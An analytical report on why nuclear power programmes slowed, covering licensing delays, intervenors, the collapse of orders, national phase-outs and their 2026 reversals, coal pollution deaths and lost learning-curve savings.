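At 10 percent interest, a plant built in six years costs 1.37 times its construction cost before interest, and one built in ten years costs 1.72 times that amount. The four extra years make the same plant a quarter more expensive, even with no extra concrete or labour.

The timing of the delay also matters. If a finished plant has to wait for a licence, the whole debt grows during the wait. The table compares four schedules at 10 percent.

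| Schedule | Cost when the plant opens |
|---|---|
| Six years of building | 1.37C |
| Eight years of building | 1.53C |
| Six years of building, then two years idle | 1.67C |
| Ten years of building | 1.72C |

Leaving a finished plant idle for two years costs nearly as much as taking four extra years to build it. At 10 percent interest, four idle years like Seabrook's would raise the cost of a finished plant by 49 percent. A two-year wait before construction starts costs comparatively little, because the company has hardly borrowed anything yet. Opponents who wanted to hurt a company financially could therefore do more damage by delaying the operating licence than by delaying the construction permit.

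These figures overstate the real burden when prices are rising, because the company repays its debt in dollars that are worth less. If inflation accounts for 6 points of the 10 percent interest rate, the real rate is 4 percent, and a plant that takes ten years to build costs about 9 percent more than one that takes six.

The same problem affects the CBO's estimates. Ehrlich put the cost of a month's delay for a large reactor at $8.9 million during licensing and $10.6 million during construction. But $6.1 million of the $8.9 million was inflation. Cohen excludes inflation, arguing that a company could invest its money in the meantime, though she admits this assumes money markets work well. Most of the remainder, about $2.5 million a month, was the cost of replacing the electricity the reactor would have produced, which the formula leaves out.

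### Losing the argument and gaining the time

Cohen studied applications for construction permits made between 1966 and 1974. Outsiders intervened in 82 percent of the 92 cases settled by the end of 1976, and a third of the cases had well-funded intervenors. She recorded each objection and its outcome, and estimated how much longer a review took when someone raised each kind of objection, compared with other applications from the same year.

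| Objection | Rejected or set aside | Change in length of review |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental statement | 21 of 25 | +6.4 months |
| Specific environmental damage | 14 of 22 | no clear change |
| Safety in normal operation | 20 of 24 | no clear change |
| Accidents | 18 of 18 | +11.2 months |
| Quality control, evacuation and security | 14 of 14 | +7.1 months |
| Conduct of the hearing | 21 of 40 | no clear change |

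Intervenors lost more than four-fifths of their arguments about safety and the environment. When they won, the board usually ordered monitoring, more tests or some minor change. Nearly every well-funded intervenor also raised procedural objections, but Cohen found no sign that these lengthened reviews, contrary to the industry's complaint that opponents delayed plants with legal manoeuvres.

Boards set aside every objection about accidents, mostly because these objections concerned all reactors and not just the plant in question, yet cases involving them took almost a year longer. Boards could have excluded these questions from the start, but Cohen argues that they allowed long discussion because the regulator's staff had not settled them either. She concluded that delay came chiefly from the regulator's own doubts about safety, and that proposals to speed up licensing might make plants more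 dangerous.

Her figures fit that explanation, but also others. Plants with difficult safety problems may have attracted objections about accidents and would have taken longer anyway. Or the objections may have made the staff more careful. Cohen accepts that staff prepared their cases particularly well when intervenors were present. If the objections did make staff more careful, opponents caused some of the delay, even while losing every ruling. They may also have caused some of the doubts. Ehrlich, whose study was not hostile to nuclear power, says intervenors were the first to question the reliability of emergency cooling.

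Cohen's case histories give a rough idea of how much delay contested hearings could have caused. Applications from 1966 took an average of 13 months. Among those from 1970, excluding one plant that changed its site, the five uncontested applications took an average of 30 months and the six contested ones took 40. So even unopposed applications took 17 months longer than the 1966 average. The additional ten months for contested applications are an upper estimate of the delay that intervention directly added, because a river authority was mainly responsible for the longest contested case.

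The uncontested plants took longer partly because the Calvert Cliffs ruling had created new work and the staff had more applications to handle. The staff had also learned from reactors already in operation. One staff member told Cohen, "We know more about what can go wrong". Some of the delay was due to inefficiency. At Forked River, the AEC took 26 months to assemble a licensing board for an uncontested hearing.

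Ehrlich gives the public a larger share of the blame for slow licensing. He examined 24 projects whose permits came an average of ten months later than the regulator's target. He attributes about six months of delay to safety and environmental questions and about six to public participation, with some overlap. However, he lists public participation as a source of delay in only six of the projects, so it is hard to see how it could have added an average of six months across all 24.

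### Delays during construction

Plants lost more time after they had their permits. In August 1977 the 84 reactors that Ehrlich studied were on average 26 months behind the schedules their owners had announced. He divided up the delay by cause:

| Cause | Share of the delay |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand for electricity | 27% |
| Trouble raising money | 19% |
| Regulators, courts and referendums | 19% |
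| Problems managing the project | 18% |
| Labour and materials | 8% |
| Unexplained | 9% |

The NRC caused only about two months of delay per reactor. Courts and voters caused much of the remaining delay attributed to government. In 1976, Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction, and Union Electric Company had to postpone its two Callaway reactors because it could no longer finance them on time.

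Ehrlich's study seems to be strong evidence that opponents and regulators mattered less than the economy, but it explains why companies missed their deadlines better than it explains why the deadlines were so far off. He measured delay against the completion date each company announced when it received its permit. If stricter rules had already led a company to plan for seven years of building instead of five, the extra two years would not count as delay. Reactors completed in the early 1970s had taken about five years to build, while those due in the next few years would take about seven and a half. His data also could not reflect the rules that followed the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979.

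### The collapse in orders

A delayed plant can still be finished, so the larger question is why American companies stopped ordering reactors and cancelled so many they had planned. Cohen's table of construction permit applications shows how suddenly the market changed.

| Year of application | Applications | Average months to a permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 16 | 13 |
| 1967 | 25 | 13 |
| 1968 | 12 | 23 |
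| 1969 | 11 | 28 |
| 1970 | 17 | 38 |
| 1971 | 12 | 35 |
| 1972 | 6 | 24 |
| 1973 | 24 | 27 |
| 1974 | 40 | not yet known |
| 1975 | 9 | not yet known |
| 1976 | 4 | not yet known |
| 1977 | 1 | not yet known |

Companies ordered about 30 reactors a year from 1972 to 1974, but in 1975 and 1976 they cancelled more than they ordered. By 1979 new orders had stopped. Companies cancelled 108 of the 237 reactors that Piazza and Perretti count as planned since 1953.

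The timing makes it unlikely that hearings and lawsuits caused the collapse on their own. Companies applied for more permits in 1974 than in any other year, three years after Calvert Cliffs, when the industry knew that licensing was slow. They evidently thought reactors were worth the wait. But the outlook for electricity changed. Companies had planned for demand to keep growing at a predictable rate, and the 1973 oil crisis raised energy prices and made people use less. The owners of the four Harris reactors in North Carolina delayed them by an average of 54 months because of lower demand forecasts.

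Utilities ran short of money at the same time. Consolidated Edison missed a dividend in 1974, which frightened investors, and that autumn companies delayed at least 19 reactors for lack of finance. New York's utility commission investigated and found that the price of a company's securities did not depend on whether it used coal or nuclear power, which suggests that investors were not mainly afraid of protesters and regulators.

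Opponents sometimes predicted the fall in demand. At the hearing for the Nine Mile Point 2 reactor in New York, intervenors argued that energy conservation might make the plant unnecessary. The board approved the plant anyway. Shortly afterwards, the company postponed construction by a year because demand had fallen unexpectedly.

Mass protest came too late to explain the collapse in orders. The New York Times reported 341 anti-nuclear protests between 1960 and 1995, but they became common only after 1975 and peaked in 1979. They could still have encouraged companies to cancel plants later, but this is hard to test because cancellations also affected protests. Piazza and Perretti found that each cancelled reactor within 100 miles of a county was associated with 27 percent more anti-nuclear protest there, and each completed one with 14 percent less. They think victories encouraged activists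 and defeats sent them to other causes.

Economic trouble and opposition also made each other worse. Utilities cancelled many half-built reactors in the 1980s, when real interest rates were high, demand forecasts were low and construction costs were far over budget. Taking ten years instead of six to build a plant adds 25 percent to its cost at 10 percent interest, and 43 percent at 15 percent interest. A delay that a company could have survived in 1968 might therefore have ruined the project in 1981. It makes little sense to attribute one share of such a cancellation to the lawsuit and another to the interest rate.

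### Did opponents work through the regulator?

Opponents rarely won hearings, but they may have slowed the industry by making regulators stricter with everyone. Calvert Cliffs and the emergency cooling hearings are clear examples. Several researchers have looked for a broader pattern by comparing states.

In his licensing study, Benson counted the documents that state governments filed in each case. Where a state was one standard deviation more active than average, licensing took 9 or 10 percent longer. Benson calls this only a correlation. A long case also gives a state more time to file documents, which would produce the same pattern even if the documents had no effect. From the 1970s, liberal states took a much larger part in operating licence cases than conservative ones.

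*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson 2019), an earlier working paper, compares construction costs at 111 nuclear and 116 coal plants. Nuclear plants cost about 21 percent more and took about 8 percent longer to build in states whose policies were one standard deviation more liberal. The cost figure excludes interest, so the difference must come from things like design changes and labour, and any extra interest from delays would add to it. Coal plants showed no clear difference, which suggests that liberal states were not simply expensive places to build.

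This is the best statistical evidence that local politics made reactors more expensive, but it is fairly weak. The estimate for coal is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for nuclear plants. Benson had no direct measure of opposition to individual plants. His closest proxy, the number of registered environmental groups in each state, showed no clear relationship with nuclear costs.

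Protest may also have reduced electricity companies' profits. State commissions decide what return these companies may earn on their investments. Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza (2021), in *Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain*, found that anti-nuclear protests led to lower permitted returns for the companies involved, especially where the commissioners shared the protesters' politics. The protesters had not asked for lower returns, but these make any large investment less attractive, so protest could have discouraged companies from building reactors even when safety rules stayed the same.

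Opponents probably achieved more than some of them thought. Terry Lodge, an anti-nuclear lawyer in Ohio, believed the industry had collapsed under its own weight and said, "We were gnats flying around the giant's head". Falling demand and high interest rates best explain why new orders ended, and bad management added to the delays. But opponents helped to create a system in which even an uncontested plant waited more than twice as long for its permit as it would have in 1966, and in which a company could not be sure what it would have to build. This left the industry with slow, costly projects when it could least afford them. Nobody knows how many of the 108 cancelled reactors would have opened without the opposition.

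Some of the delay may have made plants safer. Benson found that reactors whose operating licence review took 10 percent longer went on to report about 4 percent fewer safety incidents a month, after he adjusted for their age and design. Most of these incidents were minor, and the longer reviews may not have caused the difference. Still, the result fits Cohen's view that the regulator was often slow because it had reason to worry.

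## How accidents and votes turned opposition into national bans

Opponents of American reactors mostly fought one plant at a time, and no federal law ever banned nuclear power. In several European countries, voters or parliaments turned against the whole national programme. An established movement had usually built opposition before such a decision, and an accident often triggered it, but someone in power also had to see an advantage in changing sides.

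An accident mainly changes the minds of people outside the movement. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites Finnish polls from around the time of the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union. Support for nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 percent, and opposition rose from 32 to 44 percent. A movement that already has experts, local branches and perhaps a political party can give these newly worried people a demand to support before they lose interest.

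### Four countries that decided to stop

Austria banned nuclear power after a referendum, with no nuclear accident to prompt it. The country had finished its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, when the governing Social Democrats called a vote in November 1978 on whether to switch it on. They expected to win, but 50.47 percent voted against, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, calls the result a sort of accident. The conservative opposition took no official position, but most of its leaders argued for a "No", and he thinks the plant would otherwise have opened. Parliament then banned nuclear electricity altogether. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came four months later.

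That American accident did persuade Swedish politicians to hold a referendum, in March 1980. All three options on the ballot promised an eventual phase-out. The option that demanded closure within ten years got 38.7 percent and narrowly lost to a slower one with 39.1 percent. Parliament set 2010 as the final date. Sweden had six working reactors at the time, and the industry started up six more over the next five years. The first closure under the policy came in 1999.

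In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on narrow questions, such as whether the state could impose a nuclear plant on a local council that didn't want one. Closing the country's plants was not on the ballot, but politicians treated the large majorities as a verdict on nuclear power and shut the plants. A later government planned to build new ones, but about 94 percent of those who voted rejected the plan in a second referendum in June 2011, three months after a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan.

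Germany's Green Party, which had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear protests, joined a national coalition in 1998, and a law of 2002 banned new plants and limited the lives of existing ones to about 32 years. Angela Merkel's government extended those lives in 2010. Within days of Fukushima, it ordered the oldest reactors to shut down, and it soon set 2022 as the end date for the rest. The accident had changed the politics, though it had not made any German reactor more dangerous. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, the state where protesters had occupied the Wyhl site in 1975. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

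### Why the French movement changed so little

France had as large a movement as Germany. In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people demonstrated against an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville. The protest turned into a battle with the police, and the movement lost much of its credibility. A German protest at Brokdorf the previous autumn had also been violent, but it put nuclear power at the top of the national agenda. State branches of both governing parties began to adopt anti-nuclear positions.

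Kolb's comparison of France and Germany suggests several reasons for their different outcomes. French parties argued about whether the state or private companies should own the nuclear industry, but hardly at all about whether to have one. A few percent of the vote for the Greens could change who governed a German state, while a similar vote in France had no such effect. German law required every precaution that science and technology allowed, so judges could examine whether a plant was safe, and in 1977 they suspended work at four plants. Nearly all the contested plants eventually opened, but the authorities issued no new construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. France had no comparable law, so opponents there could usually complain only about faulty procedure. They sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and generally lost.

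The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt made an influential argument about such differences in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compares anti-nuclear movements in four democracies. According to Kolb's summary of this line of research, movements achieve more where the political system has many points of access, such as independent courts, strong regional governments and referendums.

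Kolb, who worked for a German foundation that supports protest movements, tested the idea on 18 wealthy countries. For each country, he estimated the share of actual and planned reactors that were stopped between 1973 and 1986. He also scored the movement's strength from 0 to 8, conflict among the main parties from 0 to 3, and the openness of the political system from 0 to 12.

| | Movement strength | Party conflict | Openness | Opponents' lead in polls | Reactors stopped |
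|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 point | 100% |
| Germany | 8 | 2 | 8 | −4 points | 34% |
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 7 | −4 points | 25% |
| Sweden | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 points | 8% |
| France | 8 | 0 | 1 | −14 points | 0% |

Across all 18 countries, the strength of the movement had no statistically significant relationship with the share of reactors stopped. Party conflict had the closest relationship, followed by public opinion. Openness mattered only after Kolb left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had not started building when their movements formed. All four gave up nuclear power completely, and they lost little money by doing so because their governments had spent little on it. In Denmark, the prime minister saw polls showing strong opposition in 1976 and shelved the plans.

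These results have two problems. Kolb's measure attributes cancelled plans to the movement, but falling demand for electricity also ended many projects, so opponents surely did not cause all of the United States' 40 percent score. His measure of party conflict also overlaps with the result it is meant to explain, because a country gets the top score if a major party opposes building reactors. Despite this overlap, Sweden has the top score for party conflict but stopped almost nothing.

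Marco Giugni, a sociologist who has compared movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland, distinguishes three ways protest could change policy. It could do so directly, it could first change public opinion or party positions, or it could succeed only when it coincides with favourable conditions. Kolb finds no support for the direct route. He thinks movements often created the party splits and hostile opinion that later helped them, but he cannot confirm this because his data do not follow countries from year to year. If he is right, the French movement failed at an earlier stage than the German one, because it never split the parties. The low correlation between a movement's strength and its success would then understate how much movements achieved.

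### What changed after Chernobyl

Kolb's figures end at Chernobyl. In a preliminary draft, Makarin and two other economists studied what happened afterwards, using International Atomic Energy Agency reactor records for the 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear plant. They classed 15 of these countries as democracies, based on a standard rating of their governments in 1985, when those 15 had 294 of the world's 363 reactors.

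The draft's basic equation is

y_it = β·Post_t + Γ·X_it + γ_i + ε_it

Here y_it is the change in the number of working reactors in country i in year t, and Post_t is 1 after Chernobyl and 0 before. X_it stands for controls such as income per person, γ_i is each country's usual growth, and ε_it is everything else. The coefficient β measures how much yearly growth changed after the accident.

| Controls | Democracies | Other countries |
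|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Income per person | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Each country's own trend | −1.01 | −0.30 |

Each figure is in reactors per country per year. On the simplest estimate, a typical democracy added 0.7 fewer reactors per year after Chernobyl than before, while other countries kept adding them at the same rate. Subtracting one column from the other gives the difference-in-differences estimate, a gap of 0.7 to 0.9 reactors.

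The drop is real, but Chernobyl probably caused much less of it than it would seem from the numbers. Reactors that opened in 1987 had usually been on order since the 1970s. American companies had stopped ordering by 1979, so the number of new American reactors was bound to collapse in the late 1980s even without the accident. The price of oil also fell sharply in early 1986, which made alternatives to nuclear power cheaper, and any effect of this would be included in the equation's estimate for Chernobyl. The comparison with other countries does not solve the problem, because democracies had built most of the world's reactors and so had far more growth to lose, and some of them, such as France, had nearly finished the fleets they wanted.

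An accident could immediately delay plants already under construction. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the research, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies, and reports a larger slowdown in democracies with big fossil fuel reserves. This fits what happened at Seabrook in the United States, where a finished reactor stood idle for years. Such delays can explain a slowdown of a few years, but a permanent halt also requires an end to new orders.

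Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* likewise treats the accident as only one of several reasons for the industry's decline. Worldwide nuclear capacity kept growing after 1986, though more slowly, according to GZERO Media (2026). Democracy did not always stop reactors either. Makarin and colleagues class South Korea and Taiwan as undemocratic based on their governments in 1985. Both became democracies soon afterwards, but South Korea kept building reactors while Taiwan eventually chose to phase out nuclear power.

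The slowdown may also have made the remaining plants more dangerous. With few new reactors to replace them, companies ran old ones past their planned retirement dates, so a movement that wanted safer electricity had helped to keep some of the oldest reactors running. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by nearly four years relative to reactors elsewhere. Makarin and colleagues used a database of incidents from 1950 to 2014 to estimate how risk depends on a reactor's age and generation. They found that risk in democracies rose, relative to other countries, by about a quarter of the sample average. This figure is a prediction from age and design, and it mostly concerns events much smaller than a meltdown. Regulators may also have made old plants safer in ways the calculation leaves out.

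### Coal and oil companies as allies

Fossil fuel companies had reason to welcome opposition to nuclear power, a competitor. The American coal industry was already lobbying against federal support for nuclear power in the 1960s, and Makarin and colleagues repeat a report that the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave Friends of the Earth $200,000 in 1970. Benson notes that several leading environmental thinkers and organisations of the time also said they preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a temporary "bridge fuel".

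To look for a wider pattern, Makarin and colleagues matched campaign donations from fossil fuel companies to 37,203 individual votes on nuclear bills in Congress between 1979 and 2014. They compared each politician's votes at different times, so a lasting dislike of nuclear power could not explain the result. Politicians who received more of this money were less likely to vote for nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before it. The change was concentrated in close votes. On the 37 bills that mattered most to nuclear development, recipients had been unusually favourable to the industry before Chernobyl and were no longer so afterwards.

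Donations also rose. Makarin and colleagues estimate that fossil fuel companies gave about 40 percent more in the 1986 election cycle, relative to other companies, and nearly 150 percent more after Fukushima. These percentages are unreliable because most companies gave nothing in most cycles, and the estimates depend on how those zeros are treated. A more reliable figure is the share of fossil fuel companies that gave anything, which rose by four percentage points in 1986, compared with an average share of 20 percent across all companies and years. But oil companies also care about taxes, drilling rights and climate laws, and one can't tell from a donation which issue it was meant to influence.

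Newspapers may have responded to the same interests. In the months after Chernobyl, American papers that relied more on fossil fuel advertising published more articles against nuclear power. The increase in these articles was more than 20 percent larger at papers with twice the share of such advertising. Fossil fuel companies had not bought extra advertisements, so any influence probably came from editors who wanted to keep existing advertisers. These papers may also have served coal and oil regions whose readers already disliked nuclear power.

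The British evidence is more convincing about motives. Miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, and the government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on miners, who had just lost a year-long strike. After Chernobyl, the sponsored members each made about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than other members, in a period when the average was 0.02. They did not talk more about hospitals, clean water or health in general, and members sponsored by other unions showed no similar change. This suggests they were defending coal rather than safety in general. However, the extra speeches began only in 1987, and Parliament hardly ever voted on reactors, so it is unclear whether the speeches stopped any reactors.

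The anti-nuclear movement probably did not cause the slowdown alone, and neither did its commercial allies. The fossil fuel industry had lobbied for decades with limited success before accidents frightened the public. It cannot have been decisive in Austria or Denmark, whose programmes ended years before Chernobyl. It seems to have helped most by keeping nuclear power unpopular with politicians after the protests shrank.

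### Deaths from burning coal instead

When a country closes a reactor, it must replace the electricity or use less. If it burns more coal, the closure can kill people, because coal smoke contains fine particles that cause heart and lung disease.

The best estimates of what a nuclear phase-out costs are for Germany. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) studied the reactors that closed after Fukushima. They used hourly power plant records and a machine learning model to estimate how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from early deaths caused by the extra pollution.

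An earlier version by Jarvis and colleagues, from 2019, put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year, with over 70 percent of it from deaths. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives*, a 2020 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes their estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. These figures imply a value of roughly $7.6 million per death. Using a lower value would make the dollar cost much smaller but wouldn't change the number of deaths.

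The estimate also depends on how much wind and solar power Germany would have built without the phase-out. If it would have built just as much, coal replaced the power from every closed reactor. But the coalition that first legislated the phase-out also introduced generous subsidies for renewable energy. If giving up nuclear power made politicians more willing to pay for wind farms, the phase-out avoided some pollution that the estimate leaves out.

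Makarin and colleagues tried to estimate how many years of life were lost worldwide because fewer nuclear plants were built. Using satellite images from 2001 to 2020 and excluding China, they found that haze over the nearest city fell by about a fifth after a nuclear plant opened. They converted this into about 816,000 years of life saved per plant. They then multiplied the drop in growth, 0.301 plants per country per year, by 34 countries and 38 years to get about 389 missing plants. From these two figures, they put the total loss at 318 million years of life.

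They warn against taking this number literally, and it is probably far too high. It counts every missing reactor as a result of Chernobyl, including 173 in the United States, where orders had ended years earlier. It also seems to treat reactors as plants. The 389 are reactors, but the estimate of lives saved is per plant, and many plants have several reactors. The German study allows a rough check. Germany closed eight reactors immediately, so 1,100 deaths a year is about 140 per reactor. If each victim lost ten years of life, a reactor running for 40 years would save about 55,000 years of life, around a fifteenth of the global study's figure per plant. Reactors may save more lives in countries whose coal plants have worse filters than Germany's, but this would have to explain a roughly fifteenfold difference.

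Opponents of nuclear power reply that such calculations leave out meltdowns, which they fear most. Meltdowns are so rare that nobody can estimate their likelihood well, and Makarin and colleagues did not try to estimate the value of avoiding them. Chernobyl's emergency response and clean-up involved more than 500,000 people and cost about $68 billion. In 1991 Belarus spent 22 percent of its national budget on dealing with the consequences.

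Jarvis and colleagues answer that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. The phase-out costs €3 billion to €8 billion a year, about as much as one Chernobyl clean-up every 8 to 20 years. The comparison leaves out the accident's deaths and abandoned land, but German reactors were surely much safer than Chernobyl's. Someone who cares especially about avoiding a catastrophe could still accept more deaths from pollution rather than take a small chance of having to abandon a region. That is a judgement about values, but voters in 2011 heard far more about Fukushima than about the people coal would kill.

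The German environmental group Urgewald (2026) makes a broader case against new reactors, arguing that they run late, exceed their budgets and depend on public guarantees, while wind and solar power are cheaper and quicker to build. It also points to unsolved waste disposal and the danger that nuclear technology will help more countries make weapons. The argument about cost and speed is strong against a new reactor that would open in the late 2030s, but much weaker against a finished one, since closing it does not recover the money spent. Closure also doesn't remove the existing waste, and Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from plants it shut more than 35 years ago. The weapons argument applies mainly to countries that might want a bomb, so closing a reactor in Bavaria does little to prevent proliferation.

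### Which bans lasted

By December 2026, several countries had moved back towards nuclear power, though few had any new electricity to show for it.

| | Decision against nuclear power | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum, 1978 | Ban kept |
| Sweden | Referendum, 1980 | Phase-out dropped; six reactors running and new ones allowed |
| Italy | Referendums, 1987 and 2011 | Law for a return passed; no reactor authorised |
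| Germany | Laws of 2002 and 2011 | No reactor running since April 2023 |
| Belgium | Law of 2003 | Phase-out repealed in 2025 |
| Switzerland | Ban on new plants, approved by voters in 2017 | Parliament has voted to allow new plants |
| Taiwan | Phase-out law, 2017 | Voters rejected the phase-out; no reactor running |

Sweden's ban failed most completely. Most of its reactors were still running at the 2010 deadline, and parliament voted that year to let companies replace old ones. It later removed the remaining limits on the number and location of reactors. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reported the Swiss vote in June, but that decision is less certain because citizens can force a referendum on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures.

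Italy's Senate passed its nuclear law on 23 September 2026 by 81 votes to 51. The government has 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, and companies can propose reactors only after that. The Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reported that the government is counting on small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories and whose designs are still unproven. One poll in June found 55 percent support for new plants, with support highest among young people who do not remember Chernobyl. Another, reported in The Straits Times' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni's plan to restart nuclear power*, found 51 percent support for a return to nuclear power, but most people did not want a plant near their home.

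In Taiwan's referendum on 28 November 2026, about 62 percent supported ending the "nuclear-free homeland" policy, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). Holding the vote alongside local elections was important, because in August 2025 a majority had backed restarting a plant but too few people had voted for the result to count. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) reported that turnout rose from about 30 to 63 percent. In Business Standard's *Taiwan votes to end nuclear-free policy, opening door to nuclear power use* (2026), a political scientist told the Associated Press that he had barely seen the issue in the campaign and thought the opposition had used it to bring out its supporters.

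The vote does not restart any reactors by itself. ABC Color's *El Gobierno taiwanés pide "debate racional" con oposición* (2026) reported that the government had reminded people that a 2002 environmental law still contains the nuclear-free goal. The cabinet also insists on assured safety, social consensus and a solution for the waste. Taiwanese voters had already rejected the phase-out deadline in 2018, but the government kept closing reactors as their licences expired, the last of them in May 2025. The Maanshan plant still exists, and its owner could restart it in about two years.

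Politicians gave similar reasons for these reversals, most prominently energy security. Italy's government cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rise in energy prices caused by fighting in the Middle East. Taiwan depends on fuel imported by sea, and an enemy could block those shipments. Climate policy probably contributed to the reversals, but it explains their timing poorly. Climate change was already a major issue in 2011, when Italians voted overwhelmingly against nuclear power, and Germany closed its last reactors while trying to cut its emissions quickly. Taiwan also had a commercial reason to cut emissions, because the European Union has introduced a carbon charge on some imports.

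Data centres played a larger part in Taiwan than in Italy. President Lai Ching-te, whose party had opposed nuclear power for decades, mentioned electricity demand from AI when he announced in March 2026 that two closed plants could be considered for restart, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán respalda en referéndum el regreso de energía nuclear* (2026). The opposition made the needs of the chip and AI industries central to its case for the referendum. In Italy, data centres were one item in a forecast of rising demand, and reactors that are years from construction cannot supply the data centres that companies are building now.

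Ukraine had dropped its own ban much earlier. Its parliament banned new reactors in 1990, after huge protests that were partly directed against Soviet rule, and lifted the ban three years later, when the newly independent country badly needed energy. Reactors later supplied more than half of its electricity, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*. Ukraine had the most direct experience of a nuclear disaster, but it gave up its ban quickly because it had working reactors and few alternatives. Italy's ban lasted almost four decades because the country had dismantled its nuclear industry and could buy electricity from its neighbours, including French nuclear electricity.

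## What building fewer reactors did to nuclear research

The campaigns against nuclear plants mostly left laboratories alone. Austria, for example, has kept a small research reactor running in Vienna despite its ban on nuclear power. But a halt in construction can slow research. Steady orders give builders experience, keep specialised factories open and give students a reason to train as nuclear engineers. When the orders stop, companies have no customers for a new design, and governments have less reason to pay for one.

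The Vogtle plant in Georgia suggests how much skill an industry can lose when it stops building. Its two new reactors cost about $35 billion and followed a gap of some 30 years in American reactor construction. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites an Energy Department report that blamed the overruns on inexperienced workers, late deliveries, unfinished design work and components that failed 40 to 80 percent of their tests. The second reactor cost less than the first, so the builders were evidently learning again.

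### The learning curve

Economists often assume that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If the first unit costs C₁, unit number x costs

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

where b measures how fast the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20 percent means that b is about 0.32.

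| Plants built | Doublings | Cost of the latest plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 64% |
| 32 | 5 | 33% |
| 64 | 6 | 26% |

If opponents stop construction after the fourth plant, the cost stays at 64 percent of the starting level, nearly twice what it would have been at the 32nd. Stopping at 32 plants instead of 64 prevents more construction than stopping at four instead of 32, but loses much less learning. In this model, early opposition does the most damage to a technology.

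The formula describes a pattern without explaining it. Costs may fall because builders gain experience, but also because plants get bigger or materials get cheaper. Falling costs can also increase production, since customers order more of a product when its price drops.

### Lang's estimate of the lost learning

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, argues that as experience grew, reactor construction costs fell until the late 1960s and then began to rise. He used data on 349 reactors in seven countries from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016). The data are overnight costs, which leave out interest. Lang measured experience by the world's cumulative nuclear capacity and chose a turning point for each country.

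| | Learning rate before the turn | Learning rate after it | Projected 2015 cost as a share of actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% | 9% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% | 15% |
| France | 34% | −28% | 5% |
| Germany | 28% | −82% | 7% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% | 13% |
| India | 7% | −54% | 37% |
| South Korea | no plants yet | 33% | not estimated |

A rate of −94 percent means the cost nearly doubled each time world capacity doubled. The last column assumes that the early learning rate had continued and that companies had built the same number of reactors. Lang concludes that nuclear power could now cost about a tenth of what it does. He calls safety fears, "fanned by the anti-nuclear protest movement", a likely root cause of the change, but he did not test this.

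Building more reactors accounts for very little of the projected saving, which depends almost entirely on costs continuing to fall. An American plant cost about $3,881 per kilowatt of capacity in 2015. If costs had kept following Lang's early curve, the figure would have been $349 with no extra construction, and $246 if the world had also kept adding reactors at the pace of the mid-1980s.

Completing the 108 reactors that American companies cancelled would have raised the American total from 129 to 237, a little less than one doubling. At Lang's early American rate, a 23 percent fall in cost per doubling, the last plant would have been about a fifth cheaper. That is a real loss, but it is tiny compared with the sevenfold rise in cost.

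Lang also estimates that extra nuclear plants could have prevented between 4.2 and 9.5 million deaths, mostly from coal smoke. He assumes that coal causes 60 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. AI Impacts uses 25, which would reduce the lower estimate to about 1.7 million. Lang thinks even 60 may be too low for the dirtier coal plants of earlier decades.

### Why the early costs mislead

The projected $349 is hard to believe, because even an American gas plant, which has no reactor or containment building, costs $700 to $1,250 per kilowatt according to AI Impacts. Koomey and Hultman had already argued in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007) that cost projections far from the historical median need more justification than others.

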